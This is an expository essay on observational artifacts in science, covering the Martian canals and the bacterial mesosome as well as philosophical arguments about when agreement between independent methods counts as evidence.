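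For Experiment 12, Evans and Maunder drew Lowell's canals on the disc as actual lines and left out the oases. Ten of 11 boys drew the lines without hesitation, and the other drew general shading over the area. Evans and Maunder argued that if Mars had lines like those on the maps, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

That is too strong, because the boys looked at a motionless disc in good light, whereas astronomers caught glimpses of Mars through moving air. Evans and Maunder also chose how heavily to draw the lines, and the boys would presumably have missed fainter ones more often. Their result shows that people readily see lines of that strength.

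Comparing the two discs is more useful. At 22.5 and 24 feet, all seven boys who copied the disc without straight lines drew some canals. All four boys who copied the disc with real lines from 22.5 feet drew those lines. A drawing with canals was therefore about equally likely whether or not the disc had lines, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. At 37.5 feet, all three boys with real lines to copy drew them, but most of the 11 without drew no canals. The groups were small and the discs differed in other ways, but the illusory lines seem to have faded sooner with distance than the real ones. Close up, the illusory lines also broke into separate marks, which real lines would not have done. To learn whether the canals were real, astronomers needed a better view of Mars more than they needed additional observers.

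### Lines inside the eye

Andrew Ellicott Douglass, a former assistant of Lowell's, looked for a cause in the eye. He had drawn faint canals since 1892 and believed in them until he noticed that astronomers disagreed about the faintest ones and that even one person's drawings contradicted each other. He still considered the larger canals real. *Illusions of Vision and the Canals of Mars* (Douglass, 1907) attributed many of the faint ones to two effects.

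Douglass thought that rays produced in the observer's eye could explain some of the canals. A star seems to have rays because the lens of the eye has slight irregularities. Douglass reasoned that a dark spot on a bright background must have dark rays for the same reason, and he saw them by covering most of his pupil. Certain lines on Mars were easier for him to see when he held his head in a particular position, and they ran in the same direction as two of the dark rays in his eye. The rays were also long enough to look like canals. A ray 16 arcminutes long, about half the width of the full Moon, covers 4 arcseconds of a planet magnified 240 times. If Mars is 16 arcseconds wide, this is a quarter of its disc, or more than 1,000 miles. When two dark spots on Mars lay along a ray, a canal would seem to connect them.

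The other effect was a halo. When Douglass looked at a dark spot on a white background, he saw a whitish zone around it and then a faint dark ring, about 7 arcminutes from the spot's edge. Bright areas produce a similar ring of light on a dark background. A wide enough dark band would therefore seem to have a lighter strip down the middle, and he thought this explained the double canals. Lowell answered optical explanations of this kind by saying that only 51 of the roughly 400 canals seen at Flagstaff had ever appeared double, and that each pair had its own characteristic spacing. If those measurements were sound, a halo of fixed size could not account for all the doubles.

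Douglass advised observers to expose the rays by turning their heads 20 or 30 degrees while watching the planet, since a ray in the eye, unlike a line on Mars, turns with the head. For halos he recommended changing the magnification, which changes the apparent size of markings on the planet but not the size of a halo in the eye. He suspected that observers instinctively avoided such tests. After memorising the main details, an observer wants to keep the same posture, because even a slight movement of the head can disrupt the fainter canals.

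This test works with one observer because it changes the suspected cause while the planet stays the same. It also helps to distinguish Douglass's explanation from Maunder's. The ray patterns in Douglass's explanation differ from eye to eye, so observers should disagree about the resulting lines, as he had found with the faintest canals. Maunder's explanation relies on small marks on the planet, which are the same for everyone, so observers should agree about the lines they see when the marks merge.

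### Lowell's replies

Lowell dismissed Evans and Maunder's explanation as the "small boy theory". He suspected that someone had unintentionally asked the boys leading questions, although Evans and Maunder had described their instructions and said they gave no hints. He also pointed out that when the French astronomer Camille Flammarion tried the experiment with French schoolboys, using spaced dots in place of the canals, none of the boys drew a line. This is some evidence that the illusion is less reliable than Evans and Maunder suggested. But the Greenwich boys who joined the dots in Experiment 1 were all in the same row, one of four, so a repeat from the wrong distance could easily fail.

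Lowell also objected that the experiment showed only what might cause the canals, not what did, and O'Brian agrees with him. Evans and Maunder had written that their experiments compelled them to declare the lines non-existent, but they had shown only that people would draw canals if Mars had scattered small markings. They could not show that Mars had such markings, because they had themselves put the markings on the discs, in some experiments at the places where astronomers had mapped spots. They also could not rule out that Mars had both small markings and real canals.

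Lowell accepted that people see illusory lines at the limit of vision. He had noticed this himself before Evans and Maunder did their experiments. But he maintained that the canals were well within that limit on a good night, and that they became finer and sharper as the air improved, as real lines would.

Lowell also tried to support the canals' reality with statistics. From 372 of his drawings, made in 1903, he calculated how often each of 109 canals appeared at different times, correcting for the planet's distance and the quality of the air. He argued that an illusion should remain equally visible after these corrections, whereas the canals waxed and waned with the Martian seasons. But an illusion can also change if real marks prompt it. Evans and Maunder found that whenever a boy drew a canal, some mark on the disc had prompted it. If dust covered or uncovered such marks on Mars, the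 illusory lines would change too. Lowell also made every drawing himself, knowing the Martian season and his own theory, so his expectations could have changed with the seasons.

In 1905 Lowell's assistant Carl Lampland took about 700 photographs of Mars, and Lowell reported 38 canals on them. The people who examined the photographs still had expectations, and the images were only a quarter of an inch across. According to O'Brian, half of the experts saw canals and half did not. The exposures also lasted several seconds, long enough for moving air to blur a row of spots into a streak, so the photographs could not show whether a streak was really a row of spots. Lowell thought the eye was at least ten times better than the camera at this kind of work.

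Lowell's observations of Venus give reason to distrust his judgment of what was real. In 1896 he reduced the aperture of his 24-inch telescope to steady the image and saw dark spokes radiating from a hub. He took them for permanent surface features, although most astronomers believed that thick cloud hid the surface. As C-LAB recounts, his secretary could see the markings but his trained assistants could not, which Lowell attributed to the assistants' preconceived ideas. While Lowell was away ill, Douglass set up featureless globes almost a mile from the telescope and found that he could "see" many of the markings on them. Lowell dismissed Douglass but continued to have doubts, and in 1902 he published a retraction that attributed the spokes to an optical effect.

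The following year he observed Venus again and saw the spokes so vividly that he once more decided they could not be an illusion, even though he had publicly explained them as one. The small aperture probably caused the illusion by sending a very narrow beam of light into the eye. Such a beam can make defects in the eye's lens visible or cast shadows of the blood vessels on the retina. These vessels branch out from a central point, much like Lowell's spokes.

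### Better views of Mars

Eugène Antoniadi drew many canals on Mars between 1895 and 1902. In 1909 he observed the planet from Meudon, near Paris, with a 33-inch (83 cm) telescope, the largest in Europe. On his first night there, steady air let him study the surface for seven hours, and he saw a great amount of irregular detail but no canals. According to a 2006 article in the journal *Imago Mundi*, quoted by the bookseller Ptak, he observed on just nine nights, and at the clearest moments he saw smaller, irregular markings in place of the straight canals.

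Antoniadi saw intricate detail in place of the lines. Illusory lines had also disappeared in Greenwich when boys sat close enough, whereas Lowell had reported the opposite from Flagstaff. Antoniadi was not a neutral observer, because he had doubted the canals for years and had published a map without them in 1903. His doubt could explain why he saw no lines, but not why he saw such detail instead. Many other astronomers reached similar conclusions.

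Some people continued to believe in the canals for another half-century. In 1962 Earl Slipher, who had worked with Lowell, published an atlas of photographs. LibreTexts' *A Martian Controversy* quotes him as saying that they "should remove all doubt" that the canals were real. Three years later the spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past Mars and sent back 22 pictures of a small part of the surface, which showed no sign of a canal network. Time's *Is There Life on Mars or Earth* reported that even then Clyde Tombaugh, the discoverer of Pluto, said faint markings on seven of the pictures coincided with canals that he and others had mapped. A map with hundreds of lines will match some faint markings by chance, so a few matches mean little unless someone also counts the lines that match nothing.

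Carl Sagan and Paul Fox made a wider comparison of the canals with the Martian surface in 1975, after Mariner 9 had photographed the planet from orbit. In their abstract, reprinted in ELTE's *Canal map of Mars (1975)*, they wrote that a small number of canals might correspond to rift valleys, ridges, chains of craters or linear surface markings, but that the "vast bulk" matched neither the terrain nor its light and dark markings.

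Their result showed that Evans and Maunder were right about the canals but raised a problem for the pair's explanation. In the Greenwich tests, something on the disc had always prompted the line. If most of the canals on Lowell's maps didn't correspond to anything on the Martian surface, the merging of small details can explain only some of them. The rest may have come from rays in the eye, memory of earlier maps or expectation, and nobody can now work out which cause produced which canal.

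## The bacterial mesosome and changes in specimen preparation

The mesosome is a pocket of folded membrane that electron microscopists began to see inside bacteria in the 1950s. Many biologists considered it an essential part of the cell until the early 1980s, but most now regard it as an artifact of the chemicals that preserve cells for the microscope. A microscopist can test this by dividing one culture of bacteria into batches, preparing each batch differently and checking whether the presence of mesosomes depends on a particular step.

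### Preparing a bacterium for the electron microscope

An electron microscope forms an image by passing an electron beam through a specimen in a vacuum. A living bacterium is full of water, too thick for the beam and low in contrast, so preparing it usually takes five steps: fixation, dehydration, embedding, sectioning and staining.

Fixation is a chemical treatment that holds the cell's structure in place. For example, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), Higgins and Daneo-Moore added glutaraldehyde or osmium tetroxide to a growing culture, waited 30 to 90 minutes and then left the cells in stronger osmium tetroxide overnight. Glutaraldehyde links proteins together, and osmium tetroxide reacts mainly with fatty molecules called lipids. After fixation, ethanol replaces the water in the cell. Liquid resin then soaks in and hardens,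 so that a blade can cut the cell into slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Finally, stains made of uranium and lead salts stick to some parts of the slice more than others and block electrons there. Al-Amoudi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Cryo-electron microscopy of vitreous sections* (2004) that the resulting image mainly shows where the stain went.

The membrane can change shape at several of these steps. In a living cell, it is a fluid double layer of lipids with proteins embedded in it. Glutaraldehyde holds the proteins in place but leaves many of the lipids free to move. Higgins and Daneo-Moore gave bacteria radioactive glycerol, which the cells built into their membranes, and found that some concentrations of either fixative made the cells lose part of this glycerol. Ethanol can wash out more lipid, and removing the water makes loose material clump.

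Shrinkage could also produce folds. Al-Amoudi and colleagues found that structures typically measured at least 15% larger in frozen, undried specimens than in fixed and dried ones. If a whole cell shrank by that factor in every direction but its membrane kept the same area, the membrane would have 1.15², or about 1.32, times the area needed to cover the cell, and about a quarter of it would have to fold. This calculation is only an illustration, because their examples came from skin cells and a real membrane might shrink too. But *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) describes a similar case in human cells. Fixation reduced the volume of small compartments called endosomes without shortening the membrane around them, and the round compartments became irregular bodies with protruding tubes.

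### From peripheral bodies to a part of the cell

In 1953 Chapman and Hillier cut some of the first thin sections of bacteria and saw dense "peripheral bodies" in *Bacillus cereus*. The bodies lay close to where a new wall was forming across the dividing cell, so Chapman and Hillier speculated that they helped build it. A better fixation method appeared in 1958, and in 1960 Fitz-James introduced the name mesosome for a mass of membrane attached to the cell's outer membrane. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that the name referred to the structure's position in the middle of the cell. His laboratory director in Amsterdam, Woutera van Iterson, preferred chondrioid because she thought the structure was the bacterial equivalent of the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in animal and plant cells.

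Other researchers proposed that the mesosome had a role in cell division. Ellar, Lundgren and Slepecky (1967), in *Fine Structure of Bacillus megaterium During Synchronous Growth*, studied cells that were all dividing at the same time and described the growth of a mesosome at the future dividing wall as the first step in division. In an influential 1963 model, a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and growth of the cell's outer layers pulls the two copies apart. Antoinette Ryter's sections showed mesosomes touching the DNA, suggesting that they were the point of attachment. Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969), in *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*, proposed that two mesosomes, one near each end of the cell, divided the DNA between the daughter cells. By 1974 the list of proposed functions also included secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation.

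Most of these proposals rested on the position and number of mesosomes. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes. Their regular position was weak evidence that they were real, because a fixative may fold the membrane most easily where it is growing or where something is attached to it. An early sign that preparation mattered appeared in *The Fine Structure of Chondrococcus columnaris* (Pate and Ordal, 1967), in which this bacterium's mesosomes looked like packages of convoluted tubules after osmium tetroxide alone but had a different form when glutaraldehyde was used first.

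### Nanninga's comparison

In about 1967 Nanninga began to study *Bacillus subtilis* with freeze-fracture, a method that does not need a fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with a thin film of metal, cleans away the cells and examines the film. The crack tends to run between the two lipid layers of a membrane, which exposes large areas of the membrane. Frozen yeast cells could grow again after thawing, so freezing had at least not killed them.

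Nanninga froze some cells directly and fixed others with osmium tetroxide first. In 1971 he reported only a few mesosomes in young unfixed cells but many in fixed ones. He examined both groups by freeze-fracture, so the difference could not come from comparing two kinds of image. The fixed cells also showed that freeze-fracture could reveal mesosomes in at least some conditions.

Nanninga had described the surfaces of mesosomes in *Structural Features of Mesosomes* (1968), so the new result also cast doubt on his earlier work. In *The Bacterial Nucleoid* (2023), his colleague Conrad Woldringh recalls that Nanninga was sceptical, while van Iterson saw links between DNA and membrane in her pictures. Nanninga writes that conference audiences responded with disbelief and sometimes hostility. He ended the 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in fixed cells,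 which he now says understated his opinion.

His result could mean either that fixation creates mesosomes or that living cells contain mesosomes that fall apart or become invisible unless a fixative stabilises them. A treatment can reveal a real structure, as stains revealed the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell that some biologists wrongly dismissed as an artifact.

### Counting mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells

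Higgins and Daneo-Moore repeated the comparison with another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*, and counted the results. They grew cells for six generations, treated them in various ways before freezing, and looked for mesosomes in at least 50 cells that had fractured lengthwise through the middle. Some of their results were:

| Treatment before freezing | Fractured cells with mesosomes |
|---|---|
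| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| Chilled over ice | 6% |
| 20% glycerol at 37 °C | 27% |
| Chilled over ice, then 20% glycerol | 50% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65% |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72% |

On average, about 5% of all their unfixed cells without glycerol showed mesosomes. Among glutaraldehyde-fixed cells, the figure was 78% in resin sections and 72% in fractures, so the two methods gave similar results once the cells had been fixed. The figure for osmium tetroxide is less reliable because it comes from the cleanest fractures. In most experiments, only 8 to 14% of the osmium-treated cells showed mesosomes, because the cells broke badly.

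Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes were real, even though these counts look like strong evidence that fixation creates them. They thought that the crack usually cut straight across an unfixed mesosome, which left it indistinguishable from the rest of the cell's interior. Fixatives or glycerol would make the mesosome visible by causing the crack to follow its surface. Unfixed cells should therefore show few mesosomes whether they contain many that are hidden or fixation creates them, so the low count has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these two explanations.

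Glycerol was their best evidence. Without a fixative, it raised the mesosome count about eightfold in chilled cells and more than tenfold in warm ones, and the mesosomes appeared in much the same places as in fixed cells. But a 20% glycerol solution also drastically changes a cell's surroundings, and could fold a membrane itself. Their explanation was also hard to reconcile with one of their own checks. If glycerol and glutaraldehyde make cracks follow membrane surfaces, they might be expected to do so in the cell's outer membrane as well, but they did not. Higgins and Daneo-Moore suggested that the mesosome's membrane was chemically different or reacted differently because of its surroundings.

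They also tested one way that fixation might create mesosomes. Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1972), in *Morphokinetic Reaction of Cells of Streptococcus faecalis (ATCC 9790) to Specific Inhibition*, had found that mesosomes grew when cells stopped making protein but continued to make DNA. A fixative that stopped protein production first might therefore give a dying cell time to grow a mesosome. They measured radioactive DNA and protein in cells exposed to fixatives for 30 minutes. The amounts hardly changed with glutaraldehyde and rose by 12% at most with osmium tetroxide. Untreated cells at the same temperature, which doubled in about 100 minutes, would have added more than 20%.

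This is good evidence that fixed cells do not grow mesosomes in the ordinary way. It does not rule out a physical change, because a cell can fold existing membrane without making DNA or protein.

An artifact can change with the state of the cell, so the 1972 result was weaker evidence for real mesosomes than it had seemed. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that stops protein production, had nearly doubled the average area of mesosomes in sections of fixed cells, but the same fixative may act differently on a membrane that the antibiotic has changed. Lowell reasoned similarly when he argued that the canals must be real because they changed with the Martian seasons.

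### Frozen cells without fixative or stain

To settle the matter, microscopists needed a picture of unfixed cells that did not depend on where a crack ran. In 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy used rapid freezing followed by freeze-substitution. In freeze-substitution, a solvent replaces the ice while the specimen is still very cold, and the microscopist then embeds and cuts the specimen as usual. They concluded that mesosomes were artifacts that depended on the method. Freeze-substitution avoids fixing the cells at ordinary temperatures, but it still removes their water and can make material clump.

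In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Jacques Dubochet and colleagues cut frozen bacteria and examined the slices without fixing, drying or staining them. They could do this because Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall had found that water can solidify into a glass if it cools fast enough. Glassy water can be cut, whereas the crystals in ordinary ice fracture under a knife and can damage the cell.

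In these slices they could make out details as small as about 3 nanometres, finer than the 5.5-nanometre membrane they measured in *Staphylococcus aureus*. They confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts and reported that large numbers appeared during osmium fixation. These results were much harder to reconcile with the idea of invisible mesosomes, because a slice through a pocket of membrane still contains the membrane, whereas a crack may pass through a mesosome without leaving a recognisable trace. Philosophers of science have since disputed which kind of reasoning justified rejecting the mesosome.

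Researchers trusted rapid freezing more than chemical fixation partly because it was much faster. A thin specimen freezes in a small fraction of a second, while a fixative has to spread through the cell and react with it, which gives the membrane time to move. Freezing also leaves the water in place. But freezing methods can produce artifacts too, and most microscopists need several other steps before and after freezing.

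Tsien and Higgins (1974), in *Effect of Temperature on the Distribution of Membrane Particles in Streptococcus faecalis*, found that particles were scattered at random across the membrane in cells kept above 10 °C. When they cooled the cells below 10 °C before freezing, patches without particles appeared. Centrifuging the cells could enlarge these patches. Chilling and centrifuging can therefore alter cells even when no fixative is used.

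Dubochet and colleagues added glucose to prevent freezing damage, and this could also have affected the bacteria. But glucose could explain the missing mesosomes only if it removed them, whereas glycerol had made them more common in *S. faecalis*. Cutting caused severe damage, but the microscopists could recognise it because it always followed the direction of the knife. Al-Amoudi and colleagues compare glassy water to butter or honey, because it flows under the blade and can also crack.

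Even two freezing methods can give different results. *How Teichoic Acids Could Support a Periplasm in Gram-Positive Bacteria* (2021) describes a dispute over whether bacteria with a thick wall outside a single membrane, such as *B. subtilis*, have a space between the two. Frozen sections showed a gap of 22 nanometres in *B. subtilis* and 16 nanometres in *S. aureus*. Researchers who used cryo-electron tomography, which combines pictures of a frozen specimen tilted at many angles into a three-dimensional image, found no gap in most species of this type. Both groups avoided chemical fixatives, so at least one of these results must come from another part of the procedure or from how the researchers interpreted the images.

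Not seeing mesosomes is also weak evidence if there are too few pictures. If one section in 20 contained a mesosome, a microscopist would need to examine 59 sections to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For many years, good frozen sections were hard to make. Al-Amoudi and colleagues list 11 steps that must all succeed, and someone who succeeded at each step 60% of the time would get a good picture in about one attempt in 276.

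### Varying one step as a test

The mesosome studies suggest a procedure for testing other structures. The investigator takes specimens from one source and changes one preparation step, keeping everything else the same, including the imaging method. Someone who does not know which specimen had which treatment should then count the structures and measure their size and position. If the results vary with the treatment, the treatment is affecting either the specimen or the investigator's ability to see the structure.

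Changing the strength or duration of the step gives more information, but the result may still be ambiguous. When Higgins and Daneo-Moore extended the first osmium treatment from 30 to 90 minutes, the average mesosome area fell by about a fifth. One might expect a longer treatment to enlarge mesosomes if osmium creates them, but the folding could have finished within the first half-hour, and the cells may, as Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought, have started to digest themselves.

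The investigator therefore also needs a method that omits the suspect step and would show the structure if it were present, as frozen sections did for mesosomes. The case for an artifact is stronger if there is a mechanism by which the step could create the structure. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* applied the same approach to stacks of internal membrane that form in cells carrying part of an enzyme called HMG-CoA reductase. Convoluted membranes appeared reproducibly after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. The proposed mechanism was that fixation dries out the spaces between the membranes, which must then crumple because their length stays the same.

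The mechanism that produces the bacterial mesosome is less certain. Shrinkage, loss of lipids and uneven fixation of lipids and proteins could all contribute, and the counts of fixed and unfixed cells do not show which ones do.

### Mesosomes after antibiotics and antimicrobial peptides

Researchers still see mesosome-like structures in bacteria that they have damaged with antibiotics or antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. In *Changes in the Ultrastructure of Staphylococcus aureus Treated with Cationic Peptides* (2020), every sectioned cell had mesosomes after treatment with either of two peptides. The disinfectant chlorhexidine produced large layered membranes near the dividing wall but no typical mesosomes. In *Riboflavin-Vancomycin Conjugate Enables Simultaneous Antibiotic Photo-Release and Photodynamic Killing* (2023), the structures appeared only in cells given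 a light-activated antibiotic, not in untreated cells.

If treated and untreated cells went through the same fixation, a difference between them is evidence that the treatment had an effect. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus* (2022) accepts that mesosomes are fixation artifacts but still takes them as a sign of altered membranes. After 12 hours with the toxin diaphorin, *B. subtilis* cells often contained mesosomes and had rough surfaces, while untreated cells were smooth and had no conspicuous mesosomes.

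Other measurements support this reading. In *Mechanism of action of sprG1-encoded type I toxins in Staphylococcus aureus* (2023), researchers made bacteria produce large amounts of their own toxic peptides. Mesosome-like structures appeared in many cells within 20 minutes, when the membranes had already lost their electrical charge difference and become leaky. Nisin, another antimicrobial peptide, burst the cells and left them empty. The structures therefore seem to accompany certain kinds of membrane damage rather than cell death in general.

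But the damage could be real even if the folds are artifacts. A drug might fold the membrane of a living cell, or it might weaken the membrane so that the fixative folds it later. Both explanations predict mesosomes in cells treated before fixation, and few in cells that are only fixed. Telling them apart would require dividing a treated culture in two, fixing one half and rapidly freezing the other. Folds in the frozen half would favour the first explanation.

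The fixed control cells in these experiments had no mesosomes, which also complicates the older explanation that fixation alone creates them. In 1974, mesosomes appeared in about three-quarters of fixed *S. faecalis* cells. Differences in species, growth or fixation recipe may explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the chemicals produce mesosomes only when the membrane is already susceptible.

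Recent cryo-electron work has shown that drugs can distort bacterial membranes in cells prepared without fixative. In *Bactericidal effect of tetracycline in E. coli strain ED1a* (2024), researchers treated *E. coli* with the antibiotic tetracycline for 30 minutes, froze the cells, thinned them with an ion beam and examined them by cryo-electron tomography. The membranes of one gut strain were severely wavy. This makes it more plausible that some drug-induced folds are real, although a wavy membrane is not the same as an internal pocket.

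Some researchers also maintain that mesosomes have a normal function. *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2017) treats them as distinctive bacterial structures and links them to hydrogen peroxide, a reactive chemical that cells produce. More surprisingly, *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, 2026) reports mesosomes in a bacterium with a thin wall between two membranes.

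Osmium fixation is unlikely to have caused the mesosomes in a cryo-electron tomography image of *D. acidovorans*. If other laboratories find the same structures after varying how they grow, chill and collect the cells, at least one species probably does have infoldings that can be called mesosomes. That would not show that the mesosomes of the 1960s were real, because Dubochet and colleagues' evidence against them came from different bacteria, in which the structures appeared when osmium was added.

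## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Scientists often accept a structure or effect as real because they have found it with more than one method. This is good reasoning if the methods are independent, meaning they would not fail for the same reason. But for about 15 years microscopists found mesosomes in bacteria prepared in several ways, and most biologists now think mesosomes are an artifact. Since 1993 philosophers and historians have argued over whether the mesosome case discredits reasoning from agreement or is only an example of using it badly.

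### Dense bodies in blood platelets

The philosopher Ian Hacking gives the best-known defence of such reasoning in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. His example is the platelet, a small cell fragment in the blood. A low-powered electron microscope shows dark dots in platelets, called dense bodies, which block electrons without any stain. Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that the microscope was producing the dots.

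Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them in an electron microscope. He then chose slices with striking arrangements of dots, stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed them in a fluorescence microscope, which records the light the dye gives off. The letters let him find the same part of the same platelet in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of looking at the pictures Skaer knew he had been wrong.

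In his argument from coincidence, Hacking points out that blocking electrons and giving off fluorescent light are unrelated physical processes. If both produced false dots, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for the dots to form the same pattern time after time.

Much of the argument's strength comes from the positions of the dots. Suppose a slice contains five dots and both microscopes can distinguish 100 positions. Five dots can be arranged in 100 positions in about 75 million ways, so five false dots scattered at random would match the first picture about once in 75 million tries. If the two methods had agreed only that there were about five dots, chance would be a much better explanation.

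But this calculation only counts against the explanation that two separate faults produced the match. Skaer put the same slices in both microscopes, so a speck of dirt, or a clump of material that the knife had pushed together, would also appear in the same place in both images if it blocked electrons and took up the stain. The match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 against that explanation.

Other images make it unlikely that the granules are dirt or knife damage. An electron micrograph in the Cell Image Library shows a whole, unsliced, unfixed platelet, and its granules are still dark because they contain calcium. According to *Investigation of Cathodoluminescence of Hydrated Fluorescent Stained Platelets Using an SEM*, a fluorescent dye called mepacrine stains these granules specifically. To be stained, a granule must contain something the dye binds to, which is a different property from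 blocking electrons.

Hacking did not think agreement was conclusive. He compared it to seeing dark patches in the same place on a hot road from several viewpoints and concluding that they are puddles and not a mirage, a conclusion that could still be wrong. He also thought that pictures need support from biochemistry and from experiments that interfere with the cell, such as injecting fluid into the part one is looking at.

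He also argued from the way the metal grids are made. Manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal in the same pattern. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the same letters, which is excellent evidence that the microscopes are accurate. But fixing and drying, which don't shrivel a metal grid, might shrivel a bacterium, and an accurate microscope would then faithfully show the altered cell.

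### Wimsatt's general account

The philosopher William Wimsatt described this kind of reasoning in general terms in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). He called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. The procedure is to examine several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving something, look for what they have in common, find the conditions under which it stays the same, and explain the cases where it does not.

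Wimsatt took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who compared mathematical models that each simplified nature differently. Levins called such models "independent lies" and trusted the conclusions they shared.

Wimsatt supported the idea with a calculation from reliability engineering. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a probability $p_0$ of being wrong, the whole chain of $m$ steps is sound with probability

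$$(1-p_0)^m$$

whereas the probability that $m$ independent one-step routes to the same conclusion are all unsound is

$$p_0^m$$

If each step has an independent 10% chance of error, a method with ten steps in sequence will be free of errors only about 35% of the time, but three one-step methods will all fail only once in 1,000 times.

This is the right calculation for someone who needs at least one method to be sound. But someone judging whether a finding is an artifact needs to know how often the methods would agree if the finding were false. Methods with unrelated faults usually give different wrong answers, so their agreement on a detailed pattern can be even stronger evidence than the formula suggests. The formula does not apply if the methods share a fault, because they would then give the same wrong answer.

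Wimsatt called the second situation illusory robustness and warned that good investigators can miss it for a long time. His main example was group selection, the idea that natural selection acts between whole groups as well as between individuals. In 1978, the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm opposing individual selection.

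Wade then found five simplifying assumptions that many of the models shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. Every model made at least three of the five, so any two models shared at least one assumption, and no two of the twelve were fully independent. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared prejudice against it is a poor explanation for the overlap. Wimsatt thought that they had all fallen into the habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

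The beetle results showed that group selection can be powerful in a laboratory, not that it is common in nature, so the models' conclusion about nature could still be right. But the agreement among the twelve models was much weaker evidence for that conclusion than it would appear from their number.

Methods can also agree because none of them is sensitive to what they are meant to measure. Two thermometers stuck at 20 °C, for example, will always agree. Wimsatt credits the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske with a check for this problem in their 1959 work on psychological tests. Two tests of the same trait should agree, but tests of different traits should also be able to give different results.

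### How a shared fault limits the evidence

Take four methods, each of which reports a phenomenon 90% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it is not. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the methods are independent and all four report the phenomenon, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.3^4} = 3^4 = 81$$

If the four methods always succeed or fail together, the first report settles what the others will be, and the ratio is still 3.

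Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that, when the phenomenon is not real, there is a probability $s$ that a single shared fault will make all four methods report it anyway. Otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each method's total false-alarm rate at 30%. Tested one at a time, the methods would look exactly as good as before. For someone who began with a 20% belief in the phenomenon, four positive reports would have these effects:

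| Relation between the methods | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the phenomenon is real |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 81 | 95% |
| 1% chance of a shared fault | 38 | 90% |
| 10% chance of a shared fault | 6.4 | 62% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 3 | 43% |

A 10% chance of a shared fault removes most of the value of having four methods, and a fifth or a fiftieth would not restore it. Even if every method always detected a real phenomenon, the false agreement would still occur with a probability of at least $s$, so

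$$\text{likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ at 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10. Anyone who reaches that limit should try to remove the suspected fault before adding more methods. The same limit applied to the Greenwich schoolboys' agreement about canals.

### What the mesosome did to the argument

Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of science, used the mesosome in 1993 to test whether robustness can separate real structures from artifacts, and concluded that it cannot. For 15 years, microscopists prepared bacteria with a variety of techniques and took the pictures as support for the mesosome, before deciding that those same techniques were producing it. Sylvia Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his case to answer it. Rasmussen also saw signs of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Researchers judge whether a technique is working by whether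 it gives the correct result, but the correct result is what they are using the technique to find out.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore's 1974 counts show how misleading the agreement between methods could be. Resin sections and freeze-fractures showed similar numbers of mesosomes in cells fixed with glutaraldehyde. The two methods form images in very different ways, so by Hacking's reasoning neither was likely to have created the mesosomes, and that still looks right. But both methods used cells already treated with the same fixative, so their agreement could not rule out the fixative as the cause.

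Culp replied that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. She argued that the more robust body of data ultimately counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists did use robustness to reject it and were justified in doing so. In a second paper, *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp (1995) answered Collins. She accepted that scientists need theory to interpret the raw output of any technique, but argued that they can escape the circle by using several techniques that depend on theory in different ways. She argued that this could even free them from assumptions that everyone in the field shares.

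When techniques agree, their number matters less than whether they rely on the same assumption. Two chemical fixatives are not very different techniques, because microscopists who use either one assume that the membrane stays in place while the chemical acts. Frozen sections and freeze-fracture of unfixed cells do not need this assumption, and they showed few mesosomes or none.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubted that microbiologists relied much on robustness. He thought they used what he calls reliable process reasoning, working out which experimental process was reliable and then accepting what it showed. Dubochet's frozen sections illustrate the appeal of this approach, because their fine resolution and recognisable pattern of cutting damage were reasons to trust them whatever other methods showed. The approach also gives some guidance when methods disagree, as they did over the mesosome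 in the 1970s, whereas counting the methods on each side would be a poor way to decide.

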